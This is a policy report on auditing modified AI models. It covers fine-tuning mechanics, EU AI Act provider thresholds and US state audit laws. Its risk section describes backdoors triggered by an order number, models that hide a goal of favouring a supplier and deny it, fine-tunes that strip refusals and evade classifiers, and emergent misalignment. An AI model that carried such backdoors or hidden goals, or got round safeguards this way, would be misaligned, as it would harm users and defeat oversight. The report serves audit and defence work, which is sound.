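# What Documentation Third-Party Auditors Should Require from Organizations That Modify AI Models

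## What counts as modifying a model, and what could an auditor ask to see?

A large language model consists of a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to process text. A developer sets the weights by training. Training software runs the model on a huge body of text, measures how badly it predicted each next token (a word or a piece of one), and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Further training adds safeguards, such as refusing to explain how to build a weapon, which are stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do.

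Most organizations that develop AI systems start with a model that somebody else trained and change it to suit their own work. The change can remove safeguards, add behaviour that nobody intended, or conceal behaviour that somebody did intend. A third-party auditor checks the model from outside the organization, so how much the auditor can find depends on what the organization hands over.

Modified models are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members across five generations, so an auditor may well have to examine a modified version of an already modified model.

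Suppose a software firm wants a model to answer its customers' support questions. It downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) with 8 billion parameters. The developer trained this model on 15 trillion tokens. The firm trains it further on 10,000 of its own support conversations, which contain about 10 million tokens, or one for every 1.5 million the developer used.

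### Changing the weights

The support firm's modification is fine-tuning. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines fine-tuning as further training after the first large training run, typically on a much smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change all 8 billion weights. The firm instead uses a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), to train an adapter.

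The weights of a model sit in large grids, or matrices. Take one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models of this scale. The firm freezes its 16.8 million numbers and trains two thin matrices alongside: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The shared dimension, 16, is the adapter's rank. B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original matrix. Thinking Machines, a company that runs a fine-tuning service for open-weight models, gives the rule for folding them back in, which in the notation used here reads:

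W(modified) = W(original) + (α / r) × B × A

Here r is the rank and α is a scaling number the engineer picks. Everything after the plus sign is the weight difference, ΔW. Multiplying B by A gives a value for each of the matrix's 16.8 million weights, so a small adapter can alter every one of them, though only in patterns built from 16 directions. If the firm attaches adapters to all the large matrices, the adapters contain roughly 40 million numbers, half a percent of the model.

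The firm can keep the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the original model's weights and ship the result as an ordinary model. After merging, nothing in the file marks which part came from the firm. An auditor can recover ΔW by subtracting the original weights from the merged ones, but only with an exact copy of the original model.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates replies to prompts, a scoring rule rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Because the model isn't given answers to copy, the training data consists of the prompts and the scoring rule. A modifier who hands over only the prompts has left out the rule that determined which behaviour was reinforced.

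Some changes need no training data. An engineer can calculate an edit and write it directly into the weights, for instance to cancel the internal signal that accompanies refusals. Merging combines the weights of two or more parent models. Compression makes a model cheaper to run, most often by quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer digits. Of the 18 models that developers derived directly from Granite 3.1, 13 were quantizations and five were fine-tunes. Annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) received a working definition that covers most of these changes. It counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then undergoes additional training, quantization or merging, but not if it only shares an architecture or code.

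Much of what a user experiences comes from outside the weights, because an operator can write a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), filter inputs and outputs, or connect the model to tools. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence institute RUSI, calls the trained artefact the "model" and the model together with these additions the "system". Williams and colleagues count changes to either as downstream modification. For an audit of weights, it is more practical to count only organizations that change the weights as modifiers, which excludes an organization that only rewrites the system prompt.

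An auditor still needs a record of the system around the model, because it can hide how the model itself behaves. If the support firm's fine-tune has eroded the model's refusals but an output filter catches most of the resulting harmful responses, tests of the finished product will look fine until someone gets around the filter. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that an auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

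### What can go wrong

Safeguards can weaken by accident. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets degraded the safety training of both open models and models behind an API (an interface for using a model that stays on the provider's computers). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds in its literature review that small amounts of benign data can be enough, and that using LoRA does not prevent the damage. The support firm's 10,000 examples of an assistant that always complies might produce a model that also tells a customer how to get into somebody else's account.

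Other modifiers deliberately remove safeguards by training the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. Researchers have done this at low cost while preserving most of the model's ability. Williams and colleagues describe a team that fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions, getting past both the dataset inspection and the classifiers that screened inputs and outputs.

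A backdoor is harder to notice because it shows only when the input contains a particular trigger, so an auditor who doesn't test that trigger will miss it. For example, a support model might work normally until a message includes a certain order number, and then reveal other customers' records.

A model with a hidden objective, or a hidden loyalty to some party, can act on it without a trigger. It might steer customers slightly towards one supplier's products across many conversations and deny any preference when asked. Hurel and colleagues list tests for covert behaviour and misaligned goals among the standard work of outside evaluators.

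The fifth harm is emergent misalignment, a result that surprised the researchers who found it. A model fine-tuned on a narrow task begins to misbehave broadly, including in areas the training data never covered. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and didn't mention it. The modified model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also misbehaved outside coding, for example by suggesting a hitman to a user who complained about a husband. On a set of selected questions, most of them unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

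Three comparison models did not develop the same broad misbehaviour. Betley and colleagues trained one on secure code, one to comply with harmful requests, and one on the same insecure code but with a user explicitly requesting it, for example for teaching. The last comparison suggests that the intent implied by the data matters as well as its content. The insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests, so a modifier who tests only refusals could pass one of them as safe.

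The evidence is unsettled on how worried the support firm should be. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, concentrated in families above 200 billion parameters, which would suggest little risk for an 8-billion-parameter model. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used a 14-billion-parameter model and published examples built to show the effect, and the rate of broad misalignment reached 27.7%. The choice of training data probably explains part of the gap, but small size alone seems a poor reason to skip the test.

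The evidence on prevention also conflicts. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Betley and colleagues, working with a 32-billion-parameter coding model, doubted that early stopping would work. Checkpoints, copies of the weights that engineers save during training, would let an auditor see which pattern a given fine-tune followed.

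### Audits, evaluations and model cards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) distinguishes audits from evaluations, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it, such as sending 500 harmful requests to the support model. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, for example that the firm trained on those 10,000 conversations and nothing else. In an audit, which can draw on both, a qualified party systematically examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organization meets a standard. The audit report should state an assurance level, meaning how much confidence the conclusion deserves given the auditor's access and time.

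Brundage and colleagues wrote their scheme for frontier companies that keep their weights closed. It covers a company that significantly extends a frontier model through further training, but not one that merely deploys or integrates such a model. It also doesn't treat a company that hosts a fine-tuning service as the developer of the models its customers make. The support firm falls outside the scheme because its model is small and open.

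A model card is the maker's description of a model's uses, performance and risks. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, shortly after Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which record how a dataset was collected and what it contains. Both formats were meant to inform users, and neither involves checks by outsiders.

Model cards also tend to get shorter as models are modified. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the models on Hugging Face, and for nearly all of those with a recorded parent or child. But a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards with wording that indicates automatically generated text. The parent-child links come from what modifiers chose to declare, so the data would not include undeclared parents.

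Auditors have asked for much more. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), in which the US telecommunications agency collected public comments, records a request from the accounting firm PwC for the training data, any processing applied to it, test results, and the design and results of any recalibration. Another commenter, Audit AI, set the minimum at what is needed to retrain the model: dataset, architecture, training settings, starting values, schedule and random seed. Providing all this would be hard for a 15-trillion-token training run, but for the support firm's adapter it is a small set of files, and an auditor could afford to repeat the training.

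### Four kinds of material and four kinds of access

An auditor of a modified model could ask for the training data or a summary of it, which for the support firm means the 10,000 conversations or perhaps a page describing them. The auditor could also ask for the original and modified weights, or just the difference between them, and for evaluation results, ideally from the same tests before and after the change. Finally, the auditor could ask for interpretability artifacts, the products of analysing a model's internals. These start from activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text. For example, a probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one thing, such as whether the model is treating a request as harmful.

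Most of the terms for auditor access come from Casper and colleagues. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token. White-box access lets the auditor inspect and run the weights and read the activations. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, including training data, code, logs and internal test results. Casper and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune the model for testing as white-box access, while Hurel and colleagues count it as grey-box, which is the usage in this report.

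The difference matters most for interpretability. A modifier's report on its own probes is a document, so receiving it counts as outside-the-box access. An auditor needs white-box access to check those probes or build new ones.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that the time given to outside evaluators has ranged from less than a week before a release to more than 20 business days. They define three levels of combined model access and information, from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information), and suggest that AL1 might suit a minor update to an existing model. That advice needs care with modified models, because a rank-16 adapter or a fine-tune on 6,000 coding tasks would look minor if judged by size alone.

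Packaging access into levels has another drawback: it assumes that one organization holds everything. After a modification, the holdings are often split.

| Who | Fine-tuning data | Original weights | Modified weights | Knowledge of how the original was trained | Able to analyse internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a fine-tuning API | Yes | No | Usually no | No | Usually no |
| Provider of that API | Yes, as uploaded | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it trained the original | Yes |
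| Modifier of an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often only in outline | Yes |
| Developer updating its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four can run evaluations, though the customer in the first row can do so only from the outside, so an auditor working for that customer will have to go to the provider for the weights. The support firm, in the third row, can hand over its conversations and both sets of weights, but not the 15 trillion tokens used to train the original model, and it may not know if that model already contained a backdoor. Williams and colleagues write that modifiers may know too little about the original model to spot the risks they create, and that original developers cannot foresee every modification.

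The first row has exceptions. Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains how customers can download their adapters, and because the service works on open-weight models, they can get the original model as well. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a hosted service that also uses LoRA, so a compact ΔW exists for an auditor to request. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the original model, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on January 14, 2027. After that date, auditors won't be able to run even black-box tests on fine-tuned versions of those two models through the standard API.

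## What must a modifier document under EU law?

Under the European Union's AI Act, an organization that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model usually doesn't have to document the change. The Act puts its documentation duties on the provider, roughly the organization that develops a model (or has one developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A modifier takes on those duties only if it becomes a provider, and most fine-tunes fall far below the threshold for that. Separate rules cover AI systems with sensitive purposes such as recruitment, and under those rules even a small change can make the modifier responsible for documentation.

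### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working answer. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office and will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

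The Commission measures training in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act places extra duties on providers of models that pose systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

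A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't know or estimate that figure, for example because the developer never disclosed it, the Commission substitutes a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, and one third of 10²³ otherwise. The substitute threshold will normally be lower, because most models enter these categories by exceeding 10²³ or 10²⁵. A modifier therefore has a reason to find out the real figure.

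The support firm can estimate both sides with a formula from the guidelines:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 stands for roughly two operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For the original model, 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is one third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. For the fine-tune, 6 × 8 billion × 10 million gives 4.8 × 10¹⁷. (LoRA skips part of the work, so the true figure is somewhat lower.) The threshold is 500,000 times the compute of the fine-tune, so the firm would have to train on 5 trillion tokens instead of 10 million to reach it. The substitute threshold is also far higher, at about 70,000 times the compute of the fine-tune.

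The Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one worked example it assumes a chip that peaks at 300 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed. At this rate, one chip would take 53 minutes to complete the firm's fine-tune and about 51 years to reach the threshold. An auditor could use this method to compare a modifier's declared compute with its cloud bills. The Commission tolerates an error of 30% and expects providers to record their assumptions.

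Compute is therefore a poor indicator of harm. Betley and colleagues produced broad misalignment with 6,000 training examples, fewer than the support firm's 10,000. Editing the weights directly to cancel refusals takes hardly any compute. In its guidelines, the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and it offers no evidence that compute tracks the loss of safeguards.

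In principle, the wording of the rules could cover a small but dangerous fine-tune. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, treats significant change as the core test and one third of the original model's training compute as only a rule of thumb. But the European Commission writes in its answers to common questions that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they exceed one third. A firm that reads this will probably check only whether it exceeds that threshold.

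The Commission deliberately set a high threshold so that the vast majority of developers could build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the threshold, but it expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute. It chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for modifiers of large models.

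The test applies only when one organization changes another's model. In the Commission's view, a developer that updates its own model is still working on the same model, and must keep the documentation current from the start of the first large training run, however small the update. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, the Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the host made the modification. Control over the weights may be an important factor, which would often favor treating the host as the modifier, since the host usually keeps the modified weights.

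### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but, as the law firm Heuking (2026) notes, left the provisions on general-purpose models unchanged.

Enforcement of those provisions began a few days later, on 2 August. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, access models to evaluate them and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the most advanced models, the AI Office plans to rely first on technical discussions with providers and to use its formal powers if those are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.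 Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The thresholds may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) cites an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. If the Commission changes the 10²⁵ figure, the substitute threshold for systemic-risk models will also change, because the guidelines define that threshold as one third of the figure in force.

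### What a provider has to write down

If a larger company trains the same 8-billion-parameter model on another 6 trillion tokens, it uses more than one third of the original compute and so becomes a provider. Its duties cover only its modification. It must document the 6 trillion tokens it added and how it used them, but can leave the original 15 trillion to the first developer. Article 53 of the Act requires four documents.

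| Document | What it covers for a modifier | Who may see it | Needed for an open-source release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | How the company trained and tested the change, with data, compute and energy use | AI Office on request; national authorities through the AI Office | No |
| Information for downstream firms | Intended tasks, limitations, integration, type and origin of the new data | Firms that build the model into their own systems | No |
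| Summary of training content | Sources of the new data, in broad terms | Everyone | Yes |
| Copyright policy | How the company respects copyright in the new data | AI Office; the company may also publish it | Yes |

The last column assumes a genuinely free licence, no charge for the model and no systemic risk. The Commission keeps the last two duties because published weights don't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

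Annexes XI and XII of the Act list the contents of the first two documents. A provider can follow the Model Documentation Form in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The form covers the model's architecture and size, its licence and intended uses, the main training choices, the origin and selection of its data, and the compute and energy used. It marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream firms. Companies that sign the code also commit to keeping earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model's release, so an auditor with access to them could trace a series of changes.

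Two items in the form matter particularly for a modified model: the names and versions of the models from which the provider built it and, where available, evidence of its authenticity, such as a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the weight file that changes if the file changes. With both items, an auditor could tell which original to compare with the modified model and check that the file under audit is the one the provider documented. But the form doesn't include the weights themselves, and it doesn't require probes or any other interpretability artifact.

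Article 53 requires every non-exempt provider to document its testing process and evaluation results. But Annex XI applies the detailed requirements, including a description of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), only to systemic-risk models. A provider of any other model could report good scores on customer support and leave out whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

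The public summary follows a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. In the first part, the provider identifies itself and the model, links to the original model's summary if there is one, and gives the amount of data for each type of content in broad bands. The lowest band for text is under 1 billion tokens. The second part covers sources: public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data (text or images generated by AI). For scraped material, the provider lists the top 10% of web domains by volume of content, while small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In the third part, the provider explains how it honoured copyright reservations and removed illegal content.

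The template doesn't ask for individual documents or examples. If the support firm had to complete it, the firm could put its 10 million tokens in the lowest band and describe them as customer conversations. The entry would be the same if somebody had planted a backdoor in 100 of those conversations.

The copyright policy has even less bearing on safety. Every general-purpose model provider needs one, and it sets out how the provider identifies and respects rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.

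A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model must also notify the Commission within two weeks, providing a compute estimate to two significant figures and an explanation of how it made the estimate. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties apply even if the model is released under an open licence.

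Article 53 gives private auditors no right to the non-public documents, and the Code of Practice provides for outside evaluators only for systemic-risk models. The Commission must also keep confidential any trade secrets in the files it receives. An auditor hired by the modifier would therefore need a contract that covers these documents, which may not exist for a fine-tune below the threshold.

### The separate route through high-risk systems

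The Act regulates systems separately from models. A system counts as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or is a safety component of certain regulated products. Under Article 25, an organization becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use.

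To count as a substantial modification under Article 3(23), a change must be one the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. It must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. The definition has no compute threshold, so a 53-minute fine-tune could qualify.

Answering customers' questions is not a high-risk use. But if the support firm's personnel department began ranking job applicants with the same model, the firm would become a high-risk provider, even without changing the model's weights. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* gives a similar example of a department that uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates, and concludes that manually checking the results would not change the legal outcome.

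The stated purpose of a system strongly affects whether it counts as high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarizes draft guidelines from May 2026, in which the Commission treats a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses. An auditor should therefore ask for the instructions and sales material as well as the technical file.

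The provider of a high-risk system has to document the whole system. Annex IV of the Act calls for a description of the design, the training data, changes over the system's lifetime, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. This is closer to what an auditor of a modified model would want. The Act also requires the earlier provider to supply necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had ruled out high-risk use. National authorities can ask for the file. For some systems, an accredited private body, called a notified body, examines the file before release.

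According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these duties will apply to the listed purposes from 2 December 2027 and to safety components from 2 August 2028. A system with a listed purpose that is already on the market by the first date is covered only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A fine-tune in 2028 could therefore require a company to document a recruitment system that it had sold for years without documentation. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

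### When nobody updates the documents

Most fine-tunes fall outside both routes. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must then keep the model's documentation accurate. By implication, the responsibility stays with the original provider, who did not make the change and may never hear of it, because the Act doesn't require modifiers to report back. If nobody updates the documentation, it will describe a model with different biases and risks from the one in use.

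Orrick suggests using contracts. A developer could require customers to report each fine-tune promptly, supply the documentation it needs, accept audits, and cover any fines their changes cause. The contract could also restrict the kinds of fine-tuning allowed. This might work for a commercial model with a signed licence. But the support firm downloaded an open-weight model, and a developer who wants the open-source exemption has to let people modify the model freely. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on use, but it has not made clear whether developers could require users to report every modification.

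The Commission did not specify whether several small modifications by the same company count together towards the one-third threshold, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. Different companies could also modify a model in turn, as in the five-generation Granite family, with each staying below the threshold. Under an earlier AI Office proposal, as Hacker and Holweg describe it, a modifier would also have become a provider if its compute first pushed the combined total past 10²⁵ FLOP. This would have covered some of these cases, but the final criteria do not include it.

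Branding might close part of the gap. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that puts its own name on a general-purpose model should count as its provider, by analogy with the rule for high-risk systems. Orrick reads the EU's general guide to product rules in a similar way. But Hacker and Holweg accept that a company could avoid this by choosing a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT".

### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

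Hacker and Holweg think that fine-tuning below the threshold should sometimes make the modifier a provider. They imagine a company that builds a chatbot by fine-tuning a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the rules bound only original providers, nobody would have to test the chatbot or mitigate its risks, because the original provider didn't make the change and a chatbot isn't a high-risk system.

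Regulators could presume that every fine-tune is substantial until tests show that its risks have not materially changed. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning on small datasets can do damage, but it would burden firms that may lack the skill to run the tests. Regulators could instead rely on compute alone, which is predictable but would miss the damage that small datasets can do.

The paper's own test keeps the one-third threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what the change could cause. This review borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they would be. Either part of the test can make the modifier a provider. A major new risk that is not systemic would trigger the documentation duties of Article 53, while a new systemic risk would also trigger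 the safety duties.

For example, a model fine-tuned on news reports might falsely accuse a real person of a crime. Hacker and Holweg would treat that modification as substantial however little compute it used. They would generally not do so for a model trained on well-curated industrial data. The support firm's data probably falls between these cases, since the conversations contain personal details and show an assistant that always complies.

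They make this test part of a proposal they call federated compliance, which divides the work between developer and modifier. The developer tests the original model on standard benchmarks and documents the results, and the modifier tests the modified model in the setting where it will operate. Somebody also keeps a copy of the original so that, if the modified model later produces something harmful, investigators can give both models the same input. If only the modified model produces harmful output, the cause probably lies in the change or in how the modifier uses the model.

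The proposal also includes a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which could give auditors a more reliable record of a model's ancestry than voluntary declarations on Hugging Face. Small firms would face simpler compliance requirements but remain liable for harm. Anyone whose modification makes them a provider under the Act would also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, so they could owe compensation for defects.

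The scan is the weak point because it depends on the modifier foreseeing what its data will do. Hacker and Holweg cite the emergent misalignment that small fine-tunes can cause as a reason not to rely on compute alone. But the experiments in which harmless datasets eroded safety training suggest that a scan could miss the problem too. Joint testing avoids this weakness by examining the modified model directly. A modest set of before-and-after tests, covering refusals and behaviour outside the training topic, would therefore be a better trigger for the documentation duties than a prediction, and it need not cost much for a model the size of the support firm's.

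## What do audit laws and proposals let auditors see?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor is entitled to access whatever the audit reasonably requires, but the law leaves open whether that includes training data, weights or interpretability artifacts. The law will rarely apply to a company that modifies somebody else's model. California and New York regulate the same developers without requiring audits. A bill in Congress would give auditors more access than Illinois does, and its sponsors intend it to override the state laws.

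### Who needs an auditor in Illinois?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Only large frontier developers need an auditor, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

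The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The audit would therefore not cover a backdoor that leaks a few customers' records, even at a company large enough to need an audit.

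Any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" counts towards the 10²⁶ threshold, along with the original training run. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the model exceeds the threshold.

The definitions are less clear when one company does the original training and another does the rest. Suppose the first company publishes its model's weights after training with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁵, bringing the total above the 10²⁶ threshold. The second company may have trained a frontier model, because the definition of that term counts "the original training run" without specifying who carried it out. But a frontier developer is defined as a person who trains such a model using computing power that meets the threshold.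 That suggests the person's own training has to exceed 10²⁶ operations, in which case neither company is a frontier developer.

The answer matters most when the original model already exceeds the threshold. Suppose a bank with $10 billion in revenue fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The broad reading would make the bank a large frontier developer that needs an annual audit, however small the fine-tune, while the narrow reading would give it no duties. The narrow reading seems more likely, because a legislature that wanted to audit every large company that fine-tunes a frontier model would probably have said so explicitly. The law firm Cooley also describes the law as aimed at those responsible for the most advanced foundation models. But the wording is open to dispute, and the law has not yet taken effect.

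The support firm is exempt under either reading. Its model's original training and the firm's fine-tune together used 7.2 × 10²³ operations, under 1% of the threshold. The firm would have to train its 8-billion-parameter model on about 2 quadrillion tokens to cross it.

### What the Illinois auditor receives

Illinois's AI safety law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the law that requires it to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which contains its written procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The same part requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model.

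For this work, the company must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it published under the law. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

Companies and auditors could disagree about how much is reasonably necessary. A company could argue that a compliance auditor needs only the framework, the records of release decisions and the test reports. An auditor could reply that the same part of the law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and that paperwork can't establish whether a statement is true. If a company claims that its latest fine-tune still refuses to help with nerve agents, its records can show that somebody ran a test, but the auditor would have to rerun the test to confirm the result. The need to rerun tests is a good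 argument for access to the running model. It is a weaker argument for access to the weights, since the auditor could repeat most tests through an API, and weaker still for access to the training data.

An auditor has a better claim to records of who changed the weights. The framework must cover how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification by insiders and outsiders. If an unauthorized modification leads to death or injury, the company must report it to the state within 72 hours. An auditor who wants to know whether an employee could have planted a backdoor can therefore reasonably ask for access logs.

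The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer describes in its framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a new transparency report. The auditor can check that the company followed its own criterion, but has little basis for objecting if the criterion is lax. The transparency report doesn't have to describe the modification. It covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators.

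To protect the auditor's independence, the law prohibits the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The company pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must employ or contract with technical experts in frontier model safety and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Those standards may offer little guidance for auditing a language model. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy challenge.

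Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The report must describe the audit's method and what kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should be able to tell whether the auditor ran the model or only read about it, unless the company redacts that part. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, among other things, but generally has to explain why.

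A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can sue. Cooley warns companies that regulators may use audit reports to find weaknesses, and that the findings could serve as evidence in litigation. These risks give companies a reason to interpret "reasonably necessary" narrowly.

### California and New York

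Illinois modeled its law on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, and New York's amended RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that all three laws use the same thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million and closely matching definitions. The uncertainty about downstream modifiers therefore probably extends to California and New York. Both states require frontier developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model, but neither requires an independent audit.

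New York's amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Law firms describe its scope differently. Levi and colleagues report that it also requires more than $100 million in compute costs and sets the casualty threshold at 100 people instead of 50. Davis Wright Tremaine treats the law's definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to Illinois's. The higher figures probably come from the version passed before the amendment.

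Under California's approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, supports this approach but concludes that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 begin to do that.

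The first, SB 813, sets up state-designated "independent verification organizations". The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating them. Applicants must show technical expertise, independence from the companies they assess, and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary, and under the text nobody has to hire a verifier to develop, deploy or operate a model. The text doesn't list any materials that a company must give a verifier it hires.

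But SB 813 has no compute or revenue threshold, so the support firm could use it, and might have a reason to. If somebody sues over harm caused by the "development, modification, or use" of an AI model, a court may consider that the defendant had an audit done to a recognized standard, though the audit doesn't decide the case. This is one of the few places in the American laws where modification by a company of any size has a legal consequence. A court would presumably give more weight to an audit in which the verifier had examined the modified model itself.

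The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. It requires the agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered auditors can't offer or conduct the audits the law covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes the purpose as evaluating AI models for compliance with state law. Auditors must give the company a signed and dated report and protect employees who report wrongdoing.

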